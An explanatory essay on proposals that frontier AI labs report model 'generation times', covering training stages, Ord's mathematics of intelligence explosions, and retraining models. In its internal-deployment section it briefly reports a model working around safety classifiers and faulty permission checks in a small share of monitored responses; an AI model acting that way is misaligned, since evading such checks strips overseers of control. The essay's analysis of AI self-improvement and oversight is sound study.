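# Should frontier AI labs be required to report how long their models take to train and post-train?

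## How a frontier model is made, and what labs would be asked to report

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it might be good policy to make these labs report their "generation times". A generation time is the length of one cycle in the loop where one AI system helps produce a better one. Ord was mainly thinking of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and a kind of later training that uses automatically checked tasks. What a lab would have to report depends on how it makes a model and which steps take the most time.

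The stages below are in the order in which labs begin them, though they overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare public account of how many days they take. It describes the training of a fully open model at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and is not a frontier model. The team had 1,024 chips, whereas pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands. The number of days therefore does not apply to a frontier lab, but the causes of delay probably do.

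### Data and small experiments

Developers and data workers first collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Much of this work is slow because it needs people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material that other models generated) as training data.

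Meanwhile researchers work out the recipe: the data mixture, the network design, and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each correction moves the weights. A full-size run costs too much for trial and error, so they experiment on small models and scale up what works. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. But small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and programming, so a good recipe and a poor one can look alike. Ettinger and colleagues had to find substitute measures that pick up differences earlier, such as how well a small model predicts the text of a task it cannot yet solve.

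The team's headline figure of about 56 days excludes all of this, because it covers only the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data. Given a passage, it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true continuation a little more probable. Over trillions of word fragments, called tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and patterns of argument, because these help it predict. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pretraining produces a base model.

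Pretraining takes "weeks or months", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. More chips let a lab process more text in each step, but they shorten training only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model read 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which works out at well over 600,000 steps. The main run took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and a further 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes and other engineering trouble. Two short additions followed, one on high-quality material in subjects such as mathematics and code (a day and a half) and one on long documents (about a day). Ettinger and colleagues count both as pretraining, for a total of about 47 days, though another lab might count them differently.

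### Post-training

A base model can continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is everything a lab does after pretraining to make the model useful, capable and well behaved. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want or examples from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, which makes good answers more likely over many rounds.

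The rewards can reflect human preferences, which someone has to collect. For tasks with a checkable answer, a program can supply the rewards instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a programming exercise, for example, the model writes several attempts, a computer runs each one against a set of tests, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever produced the attempts that passed. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way. Because no human has to grade the attempts, a lab can repeat this process on a very large scale. Ord observes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on RLVR.

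Post-training consumes calendar time in a different way from pretraining. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and they often cannot tell in advance which settings will work. Ettinger and colleagues put this down to theory, which is less developed here, above all for reinforcement learning. They ran each stage several times over:

- Supervised fine-tuning took about two days: 36 hours for four parallel runs at different learning rates, then some 12 hours to evaluate and merge the results.
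- Preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, needed about 18 hours of computing but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, of which the team lost at least one to technical failures.

Post-training took about nine days in total. After publishing the model, the team resumed its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The base model was unchanged. Post-training grew to about thirty days because the developers judged that more of it would help, and it did. Pretraining usually follows a schedule that the lab sets beforehand, but reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the lab thinks the gains justify the computing, which matters when comparing companies' figures.

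### Safety testing, internal deployment and release

Safety testing begins before training ends. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, the company examined, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research. Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, ran others, and their findings informed the decision to launch. Some of the work requires people as well as automated tests. Much of the testing has to wait for the final model, since most of the published results come from the final snapshots.

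The lab also joins the model to other software, such as content filters, a chat interface and web access, to make a usable product.

A lab's own staff may use a model before the public does. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released beyond it. It serves partly as a further test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know especially little about this stage. Yet a new model can start to help develop its successor at this stage, possibly well before any announcement.

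At release, the lab makes the model available to customers or the public, and it continues to monitor and update the model afterwards. The release date is inherently public, but labs usually don't disclose the dates of earlier stages. For example, the section of Anthropic's system card on training data and process gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 but no start or end date for any stage of training.

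### How one model helps to build the next

For most of the history of AI, people drove every step of this work. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading them as real-world gains in training speed. In May 2026, people still chose the research directions,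 their review of code had become a bottleneck, and no Claude model could yet design and build its own successor unaided. But each model now does part of the work on the next one. Using AI systems to do the research and engineering behind new AI systems is called AI research automation. If these improvements compounded strongly enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve their successors.

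### The proposal

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published on 28 August 2026, is almost entirely about the mathematics of the most extreme cases. Ord, who wrote it, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University. The central result is that singular growth, which in a mathematical model passes every finite level before a fixed date, requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The policy suggestion is a single sentence in the conclusions. Ord notes that generation times need careful measurement, then writes that it "may be a good policy idea to require frontier labs to report" their current ones, singling out those for pretraining and RLVR post-training.

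Ord does not say who would receive the reports, so they might go to a regulator in confidence or to everyone. He also does not say how often labs would report or which companies would count as frontier labs. His definition of generation time works for the mathematics, but it would not tell a company's engineers what to record. Pretraining time, for example, might be counted from the first small experiments or from the first day of the main run. The total for Olmo 3 leaves out everything before the main run. Early in the paper, Ord lists measures that the dangers of self-improving AI might warrant, including monthly speed limits on capability and enforced pauses, but says they are not his subject. A reporting requirement is milder than those measures. It would make labs disclose some numbers, but would not in itself slow anything down.

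Ord also doesn't say why he picks those two kinds of training, though the paper suggests a reason. Of the loops he considers, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds. He doubts that the very short loops could produce much progress, because they don't change the model itself. Pretraining and RLVR do change it, and they take long enough that shortening them would matter.

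People who favour disclosure would use the figures in two ways. The first is forecasting, since a sustained fall in generation times could signal that AI progress was about to accelerate. Ord worries about such an acceleration because safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond might not speed up with it. The second is to see whether checking models keeps pace with building them. For this purpose, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call on labs to publish how long they take to build a model alongside how long they take to check one.

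Little has been written about this suggestion, so several of the objections to it come from disputes over similar disclosures. Rivals might learn something useful from the figures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. A mandate would also raise legal questions about what a government may compel a company to disclose. Labs could make their numbers look better by choosing when a run officially starts and stops. Even an honestly reported duration leaves out the gain per generation, which is how much more capable a model is than its predecessor on a stated measure. A lab that halved both its generation time and its gain per generation would be moving no faster than before. Ord himself cautions that measurements of AI capability are so rough that forecasting from them would be extremely hard near the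 border between one kind of growth and another.

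## What "generation time" means, and what it is confused with

Ord took the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. In AI development, it is the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

He numbers the trips. If t(n) is the moment when the nth trip ends, the generation time of that trip is

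T(n) = t(n) − t(n − 1).

If the second trip ends on 1 January and the third on 1 July, T(3) is 181 days. The formula counts all the time between one finish and the next, including planning, failed attempts and days when the chips are idle, as well as training.

Generation time is easy to confuse with run duration and release interval. Run duration is the calendar time that one training run takes from start to finish, which is usually only part of the generation time. Release interval is the time between two public releases by the same lab. Anyone can calculate it from a list of announcements, which is probably why it comes up so often in arguments about the speed of AI.

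### Doubling time

A third neighbour, doubling time, combines time with capability. It is how long capability takes to double at the current rate. Ord writes A(n) for the capability reached after the nth trip and gives this formula:

D(n) = T(n) / log2(A(n) / A(n − 1))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the new capability divided by the old. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings, which is 1 if capability doubled, 2 if it quadrupled, and 4 if it rose sixteenfold. A trip that doubles capability in one second therefore has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds.

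Suppose a lab takes exactly 180 days to produce each generation of its model, but the gains grow. The first generation doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time falls from 180 days to 90, then 45, then 22.5. A forecaster who saw only those doubling times might conclude that the lab now produces generations eight times as fast, even though each still takes 180 days. This is why Ord insists on measuring generation time itself.

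Doubling time also requires a number for capability, and the result depends on the scale. Chess programs have gained points on the standard Elo rating at a roughly steady rate, so the time their rating takes to double keeps getting longer. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which has grown exponentially and therefore has a roughly constant doubling time. Generation time requires only dates and a decision about which systems count as better, without a figure for how much better.

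### One calendar, five answers

Consider an invented lab with the following schedule:

- It pretrains a base model from 1 March to 30 May.
- It post-trains that base until 14 July, which produces Model 1. After testing, it releases Model 1 on 13 August.
- It post-trains the same base a second time, from 14 July to 28 August, and releases the result, Model 2, on 12 September.
- It starts to pretrain its next base on 1 August.

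How long does this lab take to make a model? It could truthfully give any of these answers:

| Question | Dates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long did pretraining take? | 1 March to 30 May | 90 days |
| How long did post-training take? | 30 May to 14 July | 45 days |
| How long did Model 1 take from the start of training to release? | 1 March to 13 August | 165 days |
| How far apart were the two releases? | 13 August to 12 September | 30 days |
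| How far apart did pretraining of the two bases start? | 1 March to 1 August | 153 days |

A lab could choose 30 days to impress investors or 165 to reassure a regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish build time, which runs from the start of training to release readiness. For Model 1, that would be 165 days if the lab released it as soon as it was ready, and fewer if the lab held it back for commercial reasons, because the wait would not count.

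The generation time depends on the loop being measured. If the lab's researchers used Model 1 from 14 July to help make Model 2, which was finished on 28 August, the generation time for that loop was 45 days. This equals the duration of the second run only because that run started on the day the first one ended. If the team had first spent 20 days writing new training tasks, the run would still have taken 45 days, but the generation time would have been 65 days.

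If the next base model takes as long as the first, its post-trained model will be ready on 14 December, 153 days after Model 1. That is the closest figure to a generation time for pretraining, and the 90-day run duration leaves out about two-fifths of it.

Even 153 days may be too short, because the work on successive models overlaps. Model 1 was ready only 18 days before the next base began. If the lab had already settled its recipe, Model 1 came too late to help design that base. It could first help design the base after that, and on the same timetable the resulting model would be ready on 16 May, 306 days after Model 1. Ord describes generation time as the time to go around the loop, which here would be 306 days, but his subtraction gives 153. The two figures match only when each trip around the loop starts after the previous one has ended.

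Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, avoids this problem by using the time it takes for an improvement in an AI system's research ability to make research more productive through a tested successor. In the invented case, this delay is 306 days for help with designing the base model. It is much shorter for help with post-training, since Model 1 could write tasks for a model already in progress. Burtsev assumes, as plausible values, a delay of half a year in his main scenarios and 0.3 years, about 110 days, for closed labs with fast internal cycles. This delay is closer to what matters for the theory, but a lab would find it harder to report, because someone would have to judge when one model's help began to affect the next.

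### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026. According to Playtech's *Google Gemini 4 are patru modele AI*, the company presented Argon on 30 September and widened access to it on 13 October. Carbon became widely available on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. If each release counted as a generation, the gaps between these dates would imply that Hydrogen took two days to make and Neon six.

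The models are closely related. Xataka's *Google ha convertido Gemini en una tabla periódica* reports that Carbon came from Argon, and that both Hydrogen and Neon came from Carbon. All four may therefore rest on one pretraining run, which was under way well before any of them appeared. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported on 21 July that Gemini 4 was in pretraining. Google launched three other models that day and was testing a fourth, Gemini 3.5 Pro. In late September Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that base training was finished and refinement had begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'ın Türk yapay zeka lideri açıkladı*.

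A later release is not always meant to be more capable, either. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google describes Carbon as the model for its hardest projects, Hydrogen as the one for quick everyday work and Neon as a balance between them. Only the step from Argon to Carbon looks like a clear attempt to increase capability.

That step might have been a real generation. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Kavukcuoglu said Carbon built on Argon and that Google's researchers and models were working "hand in hand". If Argon helped make Carbon, Google completed one cycle of the post-training loop, but release dates can't show how long it took. Measuring that would require knowing when Google's own staff began to use each model. The headline's "two weeks" is also misleading because it runs from Argon's wide release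 to Carbon's announcement. The two wide releases were four weeks apart.

Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind cited Gemini versions released a few weeks apart as a sign that improvement could be getting faster, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. In a November interview, Kavukcuoglu credited the quicker pace partly to AI systems that help develop their successors. But he also said that much of the improvement in Gemini 4 came from investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. The releases were days or weeks apart, so the time between them was much shorter than the time the work behind them took. A faster pace also doesn't prove that the feedback has grown stronger. In Burtsev's model, a lab can speed up by adding computing power and researchers, even if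 each model contributes no more to the next than before.

Google's smaller Flash models had raised the same problem that summer. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, noted that the company was releasing Flash models at a record pace while it repeatedly delayed its flagship. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the four releases were 63, 23 and 20 days apart. The interval fell by more than two-thirds, but at least one of the four models was a revision of its predecessor, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), by contrast, states that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Google released it in November 2025, about ten and a half months before it presented Argon. That gap is a better starting point than 20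 days for estimating Google's pretraining cycle, though Google may have trained other bases in between.

### Hard cases

Measuring the money and compute that go into a model raises similar difficulties. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses many of them, because some laws apply only to models above a cost or compute threshold. Its answers also help with measuring time, though not all of them apply.

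When a lab makes many models from one base, two of them may differ by only a little fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate a whole model family, or the developer, instead of each model. Reporting one generation time per family would hide the post-training loop, but reporting one for every model would make small revisions look like generations. A workable count would record new bases separately from new versions and note which earlier model each version came from. Google's model cards already name the earlier model for some models.

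Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", makes it easy to report a misleadingly small number. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model V3 had learned from. A lab could likewise report ten days for a student and leave out six months spent on its teacher. If the lab built the teacher in order to make the student, those six months count toward the student's trip. If its researchers already relied on the teacher, the teacher's trip has already been counted, and the student's trip starts when the teacher was finished.

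Whether the student counts as a new generation depends on what "better" means. If it does slightly worse than its teacher at a fifth of the cost, it is a step back in capability but a large step forward in efficiency. Ord explains that some models of an intelligence explosion measure efficiency instead of capability, because a lab with cheaper AI can run more AI researchers on the same chips. A rule would have to name the measure, or count any model that the lab's researchers adopt for their own work.

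Casper and colleagues want developers to count the computing spent on discarded branches, and criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that they leave it out. Abandoned runs should count towards time too, but the durations of parallel runs should not be added together. When the Olmo team fine-tuned its model at four learning rates side by side, the work took 36 hours, not the six days that adding the runs would give. A failed run does count if it delays the work. If the invented lab had started pretraining on 1 February, given up and begun again on 1 March, its successful run would still have lasted 90 days, but 28 more days would have passed before Model 1. Ord's formula includes those 28 days because it measures from one finish to the next, whereas a report of run duration would leave them out.

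Continued training is harder to date. One could date the start of Olmo 3.1 Think from the day its team resumed reinforcement learning or from the start of the original run. A lab that updated a model every night would have no obvious generations. Ord accepts that some loops will lack clear generations, and notes that doubling time, unlike generation time, still works for a continuous process. A lab could choose fixed points, such as the dates when its staff switch to a new version, but those points would be partly a matter of convention.

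Some models never reach the public, so they don't appear in a list of release intervals. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a major Gemini 3.5 Pro update for June 2026, according to DonanımHaber. It was still in testing in July, and Google later cancelled it, as Xataka reports. Only Google would know whether its researchers used the model or trained a later one on its outputs. If they did, it still counts as a generation. If they shelved it, the time spent on it becomes part of the longer gap between the models that do count.

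Finally, a lab can improve an AI system without training anything. Developers wrap a model in software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what information it receives at each step. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the same model, Neon, scored 12.8% on a programming benchmark called SWE-sweep in a simple harness and 39.0% in Google's own harness, Antigravity. The comparison doesn't show how long Google took to build Antigravity, but a team or a model can sometimes rewrite a harness in hours, and a record of training runs would not include the change.

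### Which loop a rule should name

The loops Ord lists last from seconds to decades, and they can all run at the same time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the time to train a new leading model at about three months, with fine-tuning and other post-training much faster. When AI helps design better chips, the benefit takes many months to arrive because manufacturers must first adapt their factories and produce a stock of the new chips. If the improvement requires new factories, it takes years.

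A short loop can also shorten a longer one. Google used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, to make a piece of matrix multiplication code used in Gemini's training 23% faster. That cut total training time by about 1%, according to Playtech. The same cut would save less than a day on the invented lab's 90-day run, but many such savings could add up. If a rule covered only the long loop, labs would report the shorter training time but not the short loop that helped produce it.

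A regulator that asked for every loop would get a lot of noise, since a scaffold that changes twenty times a day, for example, has no useful generation time. Chip development is slow enough to track, but much of it happens at manufacturers and equipment makers that a rule for AI labs would not reach. That leaves the loops in which labs train models. Ord's choice of pretraining and RLVR is a sensible start, since both take long enough for labs to date them.

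A company that wants rapid progress will first pursue the improvements with the shortest delays, especially post-training, as Forethought argues, and will turn to slower ones as those run out. Scaffolding has one of the shortest delays, so acceleration might begin there, which Ord's two figures do not measure. Ord expects such short loops to stall quickly. Neon's results suggest that the gain before progress stalls can be large, but they do not refute him, since they compare only two harnesses and do not show whether a third or fourth would bring another jump. Capability tests are a better way to track scaffolding than measurements of time.

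A rule limited to RLVR is also too narrow. Labs may mix automatically checked tasks with tasks that people or other models grade. They would then have to decide which runs qualified, and could decide in their own favour. Ord also expects that progress may level off in subjects where no program can check the answers. Labs would then have good reason to develop other kinds of post-training for those subjects, and the rule would miss this work just as it became important. A safer rule would cover all substantial post-training and have labs identify the part that uses verifiable rewards.

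Pretraining and RLVR are also stages of training, not complete loops, so "generation times for pretraining" could mean either the 90 days or the 153 days in the invented calendar. The 90 days are how long the chips were busy. Only the 153 days are a generation time in Ord's sense, and even that measure is inadequate when work on successive models overlaps. Dates would be more useful to a regulator than a single duration. Given the start and end of each run, each model's parent, the day staff began using it and the day it was released, a regulator could calculate all five of the invented lab's answers and estimate the 306-day delay.

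## Why the length of the cycle matters for how fast AI can improve

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave out generation time. They treat improvement as continuous, as though every small gain in an AI system's ability immediately sped up research. Ord argues that this simplification makes the most extreme kind of growth look far easier to reach than it is. That argument led him to suggest that labs report their generation times.

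### The usual growth equation

Economists who model AI research usually start from an equation of this form:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects further progress. If r equals 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

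An r above 1 produces singular growth. Take r = 2, k = 1 and a starting capability of 1, with time in years. Capability takes half a year to reach 2, another quarter to reach 4 and another eighth to reach 8. The infinite series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, so capability passes every finite level within the year. The same happens later with an r of 1.1, because the doubling times still shrink by a constant factor and such a series always has a finite total. In general, capability becomes infinite at time 1/((r − 1) × g), where g is the growth rate at the start.

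Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. Researchers who use the equation think it might fit well over a large range of capability before some limit takes over.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on which of two effects is stronger. Research slows as good ideas get harder to find, but it speeds up as more efficient AI lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If the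 number triples each time instead, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

The true value of r is uncertain. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 19 others published a working paper on the automation of AI research. Its central estimates of the returns to research effort, a measure closely related to r with the same threshold of 1, run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. But Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that one estimate the working paper cites has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. That interval includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion.

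### Ord's theorem

AI development moves in steps that can last months, and Ord shows that a smooth curve can mislead over steps that long. The howl of audio feedback also grows in steps, but much shorter ones. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its own loudspeaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Nobody hears these steps, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough.

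His replacement keeps the steps and gives each one a date. The nth trip around the loop ends at T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n), the sum of the generation times so far, and capability stays level between one finish and the next. Ord proves that growth in this model is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

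The proof is short.

1. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after any finite number of trips.
2. To pass every finite level before some date, the process must therefore complete infinitely many trips before that date. It can do this only if all the generation times together have a finite total.
3. Infinitely many trips are still not enough if the gains shrink too quickly. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add more than 1 to the starting level. The gains must add up to infinity.
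4. Now suppose that both conditions hold. Every trip ends before the date given by the total of the generation times. Whatever level one names, some trip passes it, and that trip ended before the date. So growth is singular.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing to meet the other. But in the smooth equation, a larger r alone is enough, because the equation allows infinitely many rounds of feedback in any interval, however short.

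The condition on gains is sometimes easy to meet simply because of how progress is measured. Mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure how long a system works before it makes a mistake, goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's "time horizon", a widely used measure based on the length of tasks an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat similarly. A system could have an infinite time horizon on routine computer work and still be poor at learning from few examples.

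### Three schedules

Suppose the first two schedules below start with a trip that takes a year, and the third with a trip that takes six months.

| Generation time of trip n, in years | 10 trips take | 1,000 trips take | Infinitely many trips take | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1,000 years | forever | impossible |
| 1/n | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | forever | impossible |
| 1/2^n | just under 1 year | just under 1 year | 1 year | happens if the gains add up to infinity |

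If each generation of AI takes a year to produce, only ten generations fit into ten years. Even if each generation squares the capability of the last, capability after ten years is huge but finite. It also stays finite over any fixed period if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum above zero.

The 1/n schedule is less obvious, since the trips become as short as one likes. The millionth takes about half a minute. But 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, of the next eight, and so on. Each of these groups adds at least another half, so the total grows without limit. The millionth trip finishes after about 14 years, but there is no date by which all the trips are done.

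If the nth trip around the cycle takes 1/2^n years, the trips take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and infinitely many fit into one year. Growth is then singular, meaning capability grows without limit within that year, even if each trip adds only a fixed amount. The same is true if the nth trip adds only 1/n, because those shrinking gains still have an infinite sum.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary is between singular processes, in which capability grows without limit in a finite time, and all others. In the first case, the generation time falls as 1/n and each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time falls as 1/n^1.01 and the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second process is singular, even though its gains per generation are far smaller.

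His two processes also show that whether growth is singular has little to do with how dangerous it is. Suppose both start at a capability of 1, with a first trip of one year. After four trips, a little over two years in, the non-singular process has reached a number 620 digits long. The singular one has reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost a century away. A government would have far more to fear from the non-singular process. In practice, the theorem shows only that generation times limit how many rounds of improvement can build on one another before a given date.

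### How the cycle could shrink, and where it might stop

Ord traces the idea of a collapsing cycle to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. If they double the chips' speed in two years, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series ends after four years.

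Eth and Davidson give an example in which a training run takes two months and new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The lab could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or it could cut training time threefold, to 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve capability. If the lab can do this repeatedly, training times approach zero. Eth and Davidson also argue that the length of a run is partly an economic choice. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date soon after release, so labs would want shorter runs.

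Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of loop probably has some minimum time below which it yields no improvement. A floor of this sort would divide an explosion into phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
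3. Generation times reach the floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, such as the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks or of the available training data, and the curve flattens.

In a hypothetical example, a lab doubles capability every cycle. The first cycle takes 12 months, and each later one is 10% shorter. If cycles can keep getting shorter indefinitely, their lengths add up to 120 months, so capability would become infinite after ten years. If no cycle can take less than one month, the lab reaches that minimum after 24 cycles, a little over nine years in. Capability then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. The minimum cycle length prevents a singularity, but most people would still call this growth an explosion.

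The return to exponential growth in phase three also depends on each trip multiplying capability by the same factor. If each trip adds a fixed amount, capability grows linearly once the generation time reaches its floor. If the factor keeps increasing, growth stays faster than exponential even though the generation time no longer changes.

Few researchers have responded to Ord in print. The closest to a published reply is an October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, which models delay differently. In their model, the amount of AI research labour depends on the systems that existed a fixed time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on present capability. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity for every value of r. During any period of length D, the AI workforce consists of systems that already existed when the period began, so it can produce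 only finite progress in that time.

Ord had already noted that a fixed delay rules out a singularity. Li and colleagues add a formula for how fast capability then grows, in which a shorter delay means faster growth. With a delay of three months and returns of 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A lab that had achieved four doublings of capability would reach eight roughly six months later, and sixteen six months after that. The 6.4-month doubling time is proportional to the delay, so a one-month delay would cut it to about two months. With no delay, the same returns and a starting growth rate of one doubling every 4.5 months produce a singularity after about 17 months. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

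### Davidson's retraining models

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by senior research fellow Tom Davidson, gives two answers to how much the need to train each new model from scratch would slow AI progress. Both start from when AI can do all the work of AI research, and both assume that the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson estimated that training a leading model took about three months in early 2025.

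Leaving retraining aside, he estimates that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the growth equation, five corresponds to an r of 1.2. He then splits the cycle into two steps, in which the lab improves its software and then trains a new model with it. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the lab must halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth doubles the efficiency of training, which lets the lab train an equally capable model in half the time. Doubling the pace of progress therefore takes six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

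Retraining causes a larger slowdown if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace of progress, retraining means it takes two. The argument also assumes that labs can keep shortening training runs by spreading the work over many chips. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

His other method uses two spreadsheet models. Each begins just after a lab has trained the first AI that can fully automate research. In the version without retraining, all the computing power that trained this AI goes into research, and each discovery improves the AI immediately. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes into research and half into training the AI further with the latest algorithms. Better algorithms help only gradually, because at first the new training is small compared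 with the training the AI has already had. The results below are the months until capability becomes infinite in the model. N is the number of times software must double before the pace doubles.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day initial run | With retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not calculated |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

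Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take three to three and a half times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long in most cases if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concluded that the explosion was unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs had become much shorter before it began, or labs found large improvements that needed no retraining.

The estimates of a 20% delay and a threefold delay differ so much because the two methods make different assumptions about the period before full automation. In the argument about doublings, labs automate gradually and shorten their runs as they go, so by the time software progress is ten times as fast as in early 2025, runs are already short enough to cause little delay. In the spreadsheet, progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast while a run still takes 100 days. The spreadsheet is therefore more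 suitable if full automation arrives suddenly, and the argument about doublings is more suitable if it arrives gradually. The 30-day results support this explanation, since a shorter initial run brings the two methods' estimates closer together.

The spreadsheet comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting for training, because the version with retraining also has only half as much computing power for research. That difference probably accounts for part of the extra time. In the growth equation, halving the starting speed is enough to double the time to a singularity.

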